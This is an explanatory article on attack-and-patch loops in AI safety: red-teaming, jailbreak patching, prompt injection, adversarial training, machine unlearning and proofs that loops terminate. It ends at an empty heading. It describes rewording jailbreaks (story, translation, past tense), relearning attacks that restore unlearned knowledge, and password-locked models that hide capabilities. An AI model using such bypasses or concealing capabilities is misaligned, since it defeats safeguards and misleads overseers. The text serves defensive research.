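# Attack-and-Patch Loops in AI Safety: Do They Remove a Capability or Only Hide It?

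## How an attack-and-patch loop works

An attack-and-patch loop is a procedure for making an AI system safer by alternating two steps. Someone searches for a bypass, an input or procedure that draws out behaviour the developer meant to prevent. The developer then makes a patch, a change to the system that stops the bypass from working. One search followed by one patch is a round. Developers run these loops on image classifiers, chatbots, web-browsing agents and models meant to forget part of their training data. The loops clearly change how a model behaves, but it is less clear whether they remove the underlying ability or only make it harder to reach, and whether they ever end.

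Suppose a company runs a chatbot that should not explain how to open other people's locks. A tester asks outright, and the chatbot refuses. The tester then asks the same question as part of a short story, and the chatbot answers. The company writes a few hundred story-like requests, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output). In the second round, the story no longer works, so the tester presents the question as a passage to translate, and the chatbot answers again. The company fine-tunes the model on translation requests, and that rewording stops working too.

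The company has now blocked two kinds of rewording but does not know how many others would work. The model can probably still produce everything it could before about locks, since both patches only trained it when to refuse. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) describes a similar case with real models, in which putting requests in the past tense got past refusal training, apparently because the training examples had contained nothing like it. Fine-tuning on such rewordings restored the refusals.

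### The steps of a round

The attacker can be a person, a search algorithm or another language model. The defender is whoever can change the system. In general the procedure runs like this:

1. The defender sets the terms: what counts as a failure, which attacks the loop will consider, and who or what judges success.
2. The defender freezes the current system and the attacker searches for bypasses. Depending on the terms, the attacker sees only the system's replies, or also its internal scores, its reasoning or its weights.
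3. A judge, human or automated, sorts the attempts into successes and failures.
4. The defender turns the successes into a patch, by retraining the model or by changing a filter around it. Harmless requests usually go into the same training, because a model that learns only from refusals may start refusing everything.
5. Both sides settle what to carry forward. The defender can keep old bypasses in the training data, and an attacker that learns can keep its skill or start afresh.
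6. The attacker begins again on the patched system. The loop stops when the budget runs out or the searches come back empty.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a fully automated loop in which both the attacker and the defender are language models. The attacker writes 16 attempts for each of 96 harmful behaviours, the current defender answers them, and a classifier judges the answers. The attacker is then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts and so makes similar ones more likely. It goes through this process twice before the defender is trained. If at least four successful attacks are available, the defender trains on pairs of answers in which a short refusal is preferred to the harmful reply. To discourage blanket refusal, the training data also includes harmless requests, for which an ordinary answer is preferred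 to a refusal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) takes a similar approach, also rewarding the defender for answering harmless requests.

The fifth step is easy to overlook. A loop that discards old bypasses can let a later patch undo an earlier one. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained each new model on the data from every round so far. From the second round on, their human attackers had to fool both the original model and the latest one.

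### Threat models and access

A threat model states which attacks a defence should withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In the lock example, the goal is a usable set of instructions, the knowledge is whatever a member of the public can find out, and the capability is typing messages. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes the computing effort an attack needs. Access, method and budget determine the attacker's reach, meaning the set of bypasses that attacker could find.

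Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how a slight change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read what comes back. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the cases in between grey-box, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created an intermediate case by giving government testers direct access to its safety classifiers' scores so that they could refine their attempts.

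The defender chooses how much the training attacker sees. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker works only from the original request and cannot see the defender's weights or internal states. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that sees much more. It can send a draft attack to a simulator, get back a full trace of the target's reasoning and actions, then revise the draft and try again. Outsiders cannot see those reasoning traces, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses first.

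Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence that holds against such white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the specific defence being tested. Every patch in a loop therefore requires a new search for attacks, because rerunning the previous round's bypasses only checks whether the patch blocks what it was trained to block.

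### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) report this as the share of *goals* that the attacker achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that work. If a tester tries fifty rewordings of the lock question and one works, the rate is 2% by attempts and 100% by goals.

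An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The same model can therefore have a 1% attack success rate when measured on one try and a 98% rate when measured on whether any of 392 tries works, a number of tries that Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published comparison.

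Judges also add errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time. A judge that is right in 80% of cases on each system can still report a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it misses successes on the first and counts failed attacks as successes on the second. The same could happen to one system before and after a patch, if the patch changes the style of its answers. A falling success rate between rounds is good evidence of progress only when the goals, the number of tries and the judge's rates of both kinds of error have stayed the same, and the attacker has had a fair chance to adapt.

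### The min-max objective

For image classifiers, the loop has an exact mathematical form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal of adversarial training, which is training on attacked inputs, as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W_{\theta}(x,y)\,\big], \quad\text{where}\quad W_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

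The term inside the brackets, $W$, is the worst-case loss on a single image. Here $x$ is an image, stored as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, which often contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ grows as the model, with weights $\theta$, does worse at giving $x+\delta$ the label $y$. The attack is the inner problem of finding the allowed change that maximizes the loss for that image. The patch is the outer problem of finding the weights that minimize the expectation $\mathbb{E}$, which is the average of this worst-case loss over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

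Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so training alternates between approximate solutions to the two. With the weights fixed, the attack starts from a random allowed change, takes a series of small steps that raise the loss, and after each step pulls the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$. This method is called projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps per image for handwritten digits and 7 for small colour photographs. The altered images then stay fixed while one ordinary training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The next batch of images gets fresh attacks, computed against the slightly changed model. Rounds in this setting are very short, and one training run contains a great many.

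Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, explains why a training step against one particular attack should reduce the worst-case loss. For smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction for lowering that loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the functions have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. The case for the method therefore rests partly on experiment. The approximate search matters for every loop of this kind, because the formula covers all attacks in $\mathcal{S}$, but training includes only those the search finds.

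### Four settings

Image classifiers are the simplest case. The bypass is an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model gives the wrong label. The defender can specify exactly which alterations are allowed and can tell whether an attack worked by checking the label.

Language models have no such clear boundary, because nobody can list all the ways to ask for something. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. Defenders patch in more than one place. For example, OpenAI retrains its browser agent against the attacks it finds and also uses those findings to adjust the monitoring and other safeguards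 around the model.

In unlearning, the developer tries to make a trained model lose particular data or knowledge. Ideally, this removes the capability, so that restoring it is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. The typical attack is relearning, in which an attacker who can change the weights briefly trains the model further to bring the unlearned material back. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) proposes a training objective intended to make relearning harder, while *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) aims to make it slower. The later paper's analysis starts from plain gradient descent, which developers seldom use to train modern networks, so the threat model should also include the attacker's choice of training algorithm.

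In human red-teaming, people play the attacker, often with automated help. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while product teams develop the fixes. The red team imitates both hostile users and ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the company's "break-fix" cycle for a family of small language models. Staff assembled safety data, trained on it, used benchmarks to choose a candidate model, and gave it to an independent red team. They then used the weaknesses the red team found to guide the next batch of data. Developers also seek attackers outside the company. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting exploits, and government institutes that test models before release.

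### Early history

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning; NIST's account includes work from 2004 on getting past spam filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to images could fool deep classifiers. They also tried training on the altered images, but each one took a lot of computation to produce. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step that computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This was fast enough to make new adversarial examples against the current model throughout training, and they already described the procedure as learning to play an adversarial game. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues made the min-max objective central and trained against the stronger, many-step attack.

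The version with human attackers has a separate origin. Dinan and colleagues took "build it, break it, fix it" from a 2016 scheme for writing secure programs, which other researchers had since adapted to language processing. They built a classifier for offensive messages and asked crowdworkers to write offensive ones that it would mark as safe. The task was a game, and workers had two tries to earn each point so that they could learn from the classifier's responses. The researchers collected 1,000 of these messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each round.

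### Where a loop can lead

A loop may end because none of the attacks it set out to stop still works. Under the min-max objective, if the loss is small enough for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then by definition no allowed attack works. This guarantee does not cover attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$. It also depends on the true worst case, which is not established when a search fails to find an attack.

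The loop may cycle indefinitely, with each patch fixing one weakness but bringing back an old one. For example, training the chatbot to refuse translation requests could weaken its refusal of story requests, and fixing that later could make the translation requests work again.

Even if every patch holds, new variants may keep arriving. This happens when patch coverage, the set of attacks that one patch stops, is small relative to the supply of possible attacks. Practitioners tend to expect something like this. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete", and OpenAI thinks prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to online scams. Both still see value in the work, since a bypass that takes longer to find requires more resources from the attacker.

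The last possibility is displacement, in which the patch leaves a weakness in place but puts it out of the training attacker's reach. Carlini and colleagues give a standard example, gradient masking, in which a defence distorts the gradients that an attack follows. The attack fails, but there may be as many bypasses as before, and an attacker who relies on queries can still find them. The people running the loop can't distinguish displacement from termination using their own attacker, because it stops finding anything in both cases. They need a held-out attacker, whose method and examples were not used to make the patches.

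## What counts as removing a capability

A capability has been removed if restoring it is no easier than teaching it to a never-trained baseline, a comparable model that never saw the relevant data. If the capability does not appear in ordinary use but someone can easily restore it, the developer has only suppressed it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also includes a middle level, at which unlearning has weakened the internal traces of the data but an attacker can still recover part of it.

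Two models can behave alike even if only one of them lacks the capability. Suppose two chatbots both reply that they don't know how to open a lock. The first was trained on no texts about locks, but the second was trained on thousands and then trained to deny knowing how. A few worked examples might restore the second chatbot's old performance, while the first would have to learn the subject from the beginning.

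In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron in small language models raised or lowered the probability of an answer targeted for deletion, before and after unlearning. Real deletion should weaken the effects that raise the probability. For most of the methods they tried, the larger change was that new effects lowering the probability appeared and cancelled the old ones. Later training that disturbs these new effects can then make the model give the answer again.

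### Refusal and robustness

A patch against a jailbreak usually trains the model to refuse, as in the lock example, and nothing in the training objective rewards the model for losing the information. When the jailbreak stops working, the defender learns that the model now refuses that prompt. The model could do so whether or not it still had the capability, so the patch's success is no evidence of removal. The abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) refers to earlier work in which a few steps of fine-tuning undid both refusal training and unlearning.

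In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) accept that getting a model to refuse is often enough when the goal is only to control its output, but they object to calling this unlearning. They also object to using the term for methods that lower the probability of particular sentences, scramble the model's internal representations, overwrite one fact with another, or put a filter around unchanged weights.

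An adversarial example exposes an error in an image classifier, and a good patch corrects the label without removing any knowledge of what is in the picture. Other alterations an attacker is allowed to make may still cause errors, but there is no stored knowledge to delete, so a relearning attack has nothing to restore. Poisoned training data is an exception because the bad behaviour comes from particular examples, and a model retrained without them should not show it.

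### The never-trained baseline

"Never trained" has to specify which examples the model never trained on. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that usually go by one name. Untraining cancels the effect of a listed set of examples, called the forget set. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, cancels the effect of every training example of the behaviour, including those nobody listed. For the lock chatbot, the baseline for untraining one manual is a model trained on all the other manuals, which can probably still open the lock. The baseline for unlearning lock-picking is a model trained on none of the manuals.

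A low score is therefore not always the right target. If the baseline answers a question correctly because the answer follows from data it did see, the unlearned model should answer it too. Refusing to answer may also not be enough. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained a model on mathematical reasoning it had no right to use. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. If the retrained model lacks that improvement, the unlearned model must lose it too.

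Some capabilities have no natural baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a vision model could learn from almost any picture, so there is no sensible subset of the data to leave out. More often, the obstacle is that retraining a large model for every test is too expensive to be practical. Yoon and colleagues suggest stand-ins, such as a copy of the model saved before the data entered training, or a retraining study at smaller scale. Neither is a perfect match. An early copy has had less training of every kind, so it may relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to the deleted data.

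### Three tests

A claim of removal can rest on any of three tests:

1. No attacker in a stated class recovers the capability.
2. Relearning takes as long as it does in the never-trained baseline.
3. Exact retraining without the data would give an equivalent model.

The attack test is the easiest to run. A successful attack is strong evidence that the capability was not removed, provided that the attack did not supply the knowledge itself, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it was. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a failed attack as evidence only about the paths, conditions and times that the testers evaluated.

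Relearning time means little without a baseline. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that when accuracy returns, one can't tell from the number of steps alone whether the information was hidden or gone. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on retained images only, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. In their baseline, a classifier retrained without the forgotten images, that accuracy stayed at 50%.

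Matching the outputs of a baseline model that was never trained on the forgotten data is not enough to show that a capability has been removed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an ordinary model to copy such a baseline's outputs until the measured difference approached zero. When they fine-tuned both models on the forgotten data, the copy learned the capability significantly faster, so its weights still differed from the baseline's in a way that its outputs had not shown.

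The retraining test has the longest history. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, wanted people to be able to withdraw their data from a trained model. Their definition, now known as exact unlearning, requires

$$\mathcal{L}\big(U(\mathrm{Train}(D),F)\big)=\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Train}(D\setminus F)\big)$$

$D$ is the training data, $F$ the forget set, $D\setminus F$ everything else, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. $\mathcal{L}$ is a probability distribution over finished models. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data give different weights, and runs on different data could in principle give the same ones. Nobody can therefore certify exact unlearning by inspecting one finished model, so the evidence has to come from how the developer produced it.

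Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the retraining needed to delete a training example. They split the data into shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Within each shard, they add the data in slices and save the weights before each new slice. To delete an example, they return to the last save before it was added and retrain only that shard's model from there. On a dataset of purchases, this was 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the harder ImageNet photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lowered accuracy by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced the loss. They reject differential privacy as a substitute because it only limits how much any one example can affect a model. That limit is never zero, since a model with a limit of zero could not learn.

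An exactly unlearned model will pass the relearning test, apart from chance variation between runs, because models from the same distribution relearn at the same average speed. It may still fail the attack test, because any attack that extracts the capability from the baseline will also work on it. Most later work requires only approximate equivalence, which allows a small distance between the two distributions. Yoon and colleagues let researchers measure that distance in behaviour as well as in weights, and also ask for recovery tests against the retrained model. The copying experiment shows how much a purely behavioural measure can miss.

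### Usable information

Whether a model still contains a piece of information depends on who is trying to read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, the messages reveal a great deal about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For everyone else they reveal almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use:

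$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

A predictor $f$ sees $X$ and assigns a probability, $f[X](Y)$, to the true answer $Y$. The negative logarithm is large when that probability is small, so its average measures how badly $f$ predicts. The infimum is the lowest average within the family $\mathcal V$. Without $X$, the lowest average is $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$, and the usable information is how much seeing $X$ reduces it.

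A deleted fact can be unavailable to one family of predictors and still fully available to a larger one. Suppose a model's internal state holds two random bits, and the deleted fact is whether they are equal. Before looking at the state, a predictor has one bit of uncertainty about the fact. A linear predictor, which can only add up weighted inputs, does no better than chance, so its usable information is zero. A predictor that can also multiply the two bits is always right, so its usable information is one bit.

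In unlearning, $X$ may be the model's replies, its internal activations or its weights, and $\mathcal V$ describes what the attacker can do with them. Different choices lead to different conclusions about the same model. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes, which are simple predictors trained on activations, get low accuracy on models treated with an unlearning method called RMU, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences. Changing only the last part of a network, which turns internal representations into output, can leave very little information in the output, but the amount in the representations depends on the earlier part and stays above a fixed minimum.

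When the family contains every possible predictor, usable information becomes Shannon's mutual information. Deeb and Roger use mutual information to define full removal. For example, if the World Health Organization's founding date has been fully removed, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way had the date been 1949 instead of 1948. Retraining without the date meets this standard, as long as nothing else in the data hints at it. A developer can hardly ever show that a patch to an existing model meets it, because they would have to rule out every method of reading the date from the weights. In practice, "removed" always means something like "removed relative to linear probes" or "removed relative to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning".

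Xu and colleagues also show that computation, such as decryption, can create usable information. Fine-tuning can do the same by changing the weights so that an ordinary question elicits an answer the weights already contained.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They give percentage accuracy on four-option questions about a deleted subject, where guessing scores 25%. The relearning data teaches that subject, so even a model that never saw the subject will eventually learn it. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated questions before relearning starts.

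| Model | Before | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 70 |
| Never-trained | 25 | 26 | 38 | 80 | 70 |
| Unlearned A | 25 | 61 | 77 | 82 | 69 |
| Unlearned B | 25 | 27 | 39 | 80 | 69 |
| Unlearned C | 25 | 25 | 26 | 31 | 27 |
| Unlearned D | 25 | 25 | 27 | 45 | 69 |

Before relearning, all four unlearned models look equally successful. After ten steps, A stands out from the rest, having gained 36 points while the never-trained model gained one. Ten steps could not have taught A that much, so its developer suppressed the subject rather than removing it. By 1,000 steps, A and the never-trained model score almost the same, and a tester who measured only then could not tell suppression from removal. B stays close to the never-trained model throughout, as expected if the subject was removed, but this result covers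 only this attack.

C barely recovers because the unlearning damaged it so badly that it is close to guessing on everything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports this pattern in real models, where some checkpoints recovered little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that brief fine-tuning can reverse even a general collapse, restoring both the forgotten and the retained material. A tester facing a model like C should therefore try more than one relearning set before concluding that anything is gone.

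D is the hardest to interpret. It works normally on other subjects but relearns more slowly than a model that never saw the data. Taken literally, it satisfies the definition for this attack. But if D only lacked the knowledge, it would relearn as fast as that model, so something must be interfering with training, and the old knowledge may still be there. Deeb and Roger warn that methods built to slow down fine-tuning can defeat measures of relearning time. This kind of resistance also varies with the data. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, all the unlearned models recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits and more on photographs of faces, with one attack run for each result. The sensible next step is to test D with different attacker learning rates, optimisers and data.

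### Models that need a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid capabilities in language models by training them to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. A tester without the password sees poor performance at programming or mathematics, and could easily conclude that the model lacks the skill.

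Fine-tuning usually exposed the hidden capability. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the performance, whereas multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject could unlock others, even when each had its own password. Rewarding correct answers without giving demonstrations also often worked, but it failed when the locked model was too weak to produce correct answers. These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that received it later.

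The definition therefore has to state what the attacker can do and what they know. A password-locked model passes a test that uses ordinary prompts, but fails if the tester fine-tunes it or has the password. The definition also needs a rule about which prompts count. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it, and count a model as possessing one if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the capability, so it can ask a model to act as a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary. A password is allowed under this rule because a random string contains no information about how to program.

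### Facts the model can work out again

A model may also regain a deleted concept from its prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, imagine a model whose developer has perfectly deleted the concept of a tiger. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. A user can then get it to reason about tigers by describing the animal in the prompt as a big striped cat. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because a model that had never been trained on data about tigers would respond to the description in the same way.

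The developer did remove the concept of a tiger by the never-trained standard, but the model can still do what the developer wanted to prevent. The definition must therefore specify whether the target is a stored fact or the ability to work it out, and which retained facts and prompts the attacker may use. Removing the ability would also mean deleting the concepts of stripes and size, which would weaken the model's knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also need to filter content, continually blocking attempts to bring the knowledge back through the prompt. The developer therefore still has to run an attack-and-patch loop even after perfect unlearning.

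### Attacks that supply the knowledge

A long enough relearning attack will teach the subject to any capable model. Its success then says something about the training data and nothing about what the weights held beforehand. The remedy is to run the identical attack on the never-trained baseline and count only the difference. For an attack $a$, an unlearned model $M_u$ and a baseline $M_0$, this is

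$$E(a)=\mathrm{Acc}\big(a(M_u)\big)-\mathrm{Acc}\big(a(M_0)\big)$$

Removal relative to a class of attacks requires $E(a)$ to be at most a small tolerance for every attack $a$ in the class, in a model that otherwise still works. In the invented table, $E$ for model A is 35 points after 10 steps and 2 points after 1,000. The definition has to include a control and a limit on the attacker's budget, because with unlimited training the two models end up alike whatever they started with.

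Where no baseline exists, testers can choose fine-tuning data that can't contain the answer. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes a model that relearned from texts with certain keywords left out and then produced those keywords anyway. Deeb and Roger use a more systematic version. They take facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, unlearn all of them, fine-tune on some and test on the rest. A never-trained model should gain nothing from this, so any real recovery must come from the weights. The method suits isolated facts better than skills, because practice on some programming problems does help with others. Deeb and Roger filtered skill-based questions out of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark they used for that reason, and testing a skill still requires the never-trained model.

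## When the loop is guaranteed to end

An attack-and-patch loop must end within a limited number of rounds if five premises hold:

1. The attacker finds a bypass whenever one exists.
2. Each patch stops the bypass that prompted it, along with every other attack within some minimum distance $r$ of it.
3. No later patch undoes an earlier one.
4. The set of possible attacks is fixed and bounded, so that all of it fits inside a ball of some radius $R$.
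5. Some model resists every attack in the set and is still useful.

The distance can be any consistent measure of how much two attacks differ. For two altered versions of an image, it could be the largest difference between corresponding pixels.

### Counting the rounds

Each patch stops everything within $r$ of the bypass it fixes, and no later patch undoes this. The second bypass must therefore lie more than $r$ from the first, the third more than $r$ from both, and so on. Any two bypasses are thus more than $r$ apart.

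Only so many points can keep that distance inside a bounded region. Draw a ball of radius $r/2$ around each bypass. No two of these balls overlap, because their centres are more than $r$ apart. They all fit inside a ball of radius $R+r/2$, since every bypass lies within the ball of radius $R$. In $d$ dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so $K$ rounds are possible only if

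$$K\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)^d \le \left(R+\frac{r}{2}\right)^d, \quad\text{which gives}\quad K\le\left(1+\frac{2R}{r}\right)^d$$

With $R=1$ and $r=0.5$, the limit is $5^d$ rounds, which is 25 in two dimensions and 9,765,625 in ten. Doubling the reach of each patch to $r=1$ lowers the ten-dimensional limit to 59,049. These are upper limits, so a real loop could finish much sooner.

The calculation does not use the premise that the attacker finds every bypass. A weaker attacker also stops finding bypasses within the same number of rounds, but some that it cannot find may remain. The last premise ensures that the developer can always make the next patch. If no useful model resists all the attacks, either the developer becomes unable to patch the model or the loop ends with something like a chatbot that refuses every request.

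All five premises can fail in practice. For example, a patch may stop only close copies of the attack, or training against new attacks may reopen old weaknesses.

### Patches that keep shrinking

For the loop to be guaranteed to end, every patch must reach at least some fixed minimum distance beyond the attack that prompted it, not just stop some additional attacks. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a small example of a loop that never ends because its patches have no such minimum. A model has a single weight $\theta$, takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and outputs $\theta-x$. The output must never be negative, so $\theta$ must be at least 1. The defender starts at $\theta=0$ and in each round chooses the smallest $\theta$ that handles every bypass found so far.

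Suppose the attacker finds bypasses at $x=1/6$, $1/4$, $3/10$, $1/3$, and so on, approaching $1/2$ without reaching it. Each patch raises $\theta$ exactly to the latest bypass, and the next bypass lies slightly above it, so $\theta$ is still below $1/2$ after any number of rounds. The other four premises hold: the attacker always finds a bypass when one exists, no patch is later undone, the attacks stay within a fixed interval, and $\theta=1$ would solve the problem.

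Either side could end this loop. If the attacker reported the worst bypass, $x=1$, one patch would be enough. If the defender raised $\theta$ to 0.1 above each new bypass, the loop would end within ten rounds, whichever bypasses the attacker reported.

Boetius and colleagues then consider loops in which the search returns the worst violation every time. Such a loop can always repair linear models whose permitted inputs form a closed region with flat sides. The worst violation is always at one of the region's finitely many corners, and a corner can't come up again once the defender has dealt with it. A similar argument covers single neurons. For neural networks with unbounded inputs, they construct a loop that runs forever. They could not settle the case of neural networks with bounded inputs, which includes image classifiers under small changes. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement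 Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) likewise notes that repair with a complete verifier gives a safe result if it terminates, but is not guaranteed to terminate in general.

In the experiments, loops usually ended, even when the search stopped at the first violation it found. These experiments covered small networks for tasks such as recognising digits and avoiding aircraft collisions. Some runs on the digit network began with a fast gradient-based search. Once that found nothing more, they switched to a complete verifier, which finds a violation whenever one exists. The network often needed several more repairs after the switch.

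The same experiments include cases where no acceptable model existed. Boetius and colleagues tried to repair simple linear models that predict where a record sits in a database, requiring every prediction to fall within a set error. They could solve this problem directly, without the loop, using a method that finds a repair whenever one exists. It succeeded for 72% of the models under the stricter error limit and 97% under the looser one. The rest had no repair, so more rounds of attack and patching could not have helped.

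### Robust design

Engineers have used loops like this for decades to design things that must work under uncertain conditions. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) describes a general version. The designer finds the best design for the scenarios collected so far, then runs a worst-case search for the scenario in which that design violates its requirements most, and adds it to the collection. The loop stops when the worst violation is no larger than a tolerance $V$.

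Their proof uses nearly the same counting argument, but it counts designs instead of attacks. It requires the following:

- The possible designs fit inside a ball of radius $R$.
- The worst-case search is exact.
- Moving a design by some distance changes each requirement's value by at most $G$ times that distance, whatever the scenario. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

If a design violates a requirement by more than $V$ in some scenario, every later design has to satisfy that requirement in that scenario. The requirement's value must therefore change by more than $V$, which means that the design must move by more than $V/G$. Any two designs that the loop tries and rejects are more than $V/G$ apart, so with $n$ design variables the number of rejected designs is at most

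$$\left(1+\frac{2RG}{V}\right)^n$$

The formula printed in the paper omits the 2 because one step of the proof uses the diameter of the small balls as if it were their radius. The printed formula fails even in one dimension. With $R=1$, designs at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ are all more than 0.9 apart, but the formula allows only two designs at that spacing.

This theorem doesn't need to assume that each patch covers a minimum distance, because the Lipschitz condition and the tolerance ensure it. The tolerance also means that the finished design may still have violations of size $V$ or less. The exponent is less favourable for neural networks, where the design variables are the weights. Mutapcic and Boyd point out that the proof does not need the problem to be convex, which roughly means having no local optima to get stuck in. Convexity matters because it lets the designer solve the optimisation step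 in each round. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so even that step is not guaranteed to succeed. Under weaker conditions, with continuous functions and closed, bounded sets of designs and scenarios, such loops still converge, but there is no general formula for the number of rounds.

In practice, loops take far fewer rounds than the limit. Mutapcic and Boyd report that about ten are typical. In one of their examples, the loop designs an array of 40 antennas that must suppress signals from unwanted directions even if each antenna is slightly out of position. The loop had a very good design after 10 rounds and met its tolerance after 20.

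In the antenna example, robustness also made performance under perfect conditions much worse. With every antenna exactly in place, the ordinary design let through unwanted signals at a level of only 0.0026, but small position errors ruined it. The robust design let through 0.205 with the antennas in place and 0.212 in the worst case, so position errors barely affected it. Whether a model that resists every attack is "still useful" can depend on how much of this kind of loss the developer will accept.

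If the worst-case search is only approximate, it underestimates the violation and the loop may stop too early. Mutapcic and Boyd suggest searching hardest when deciding whether to stop. Another option is to replace the search with a grid. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses a finite set of points chosen so that every state of the system lies close to one of them. It requires a safety margin at each point large enough for a Lipschitz condition to rule out violations between points. A single repair step then replaces repeated attacks. Dimension is again the difficulty, because a grid with ten points per variable has a hundred points for two variables and ten billion for ten.

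### Finite sets of models

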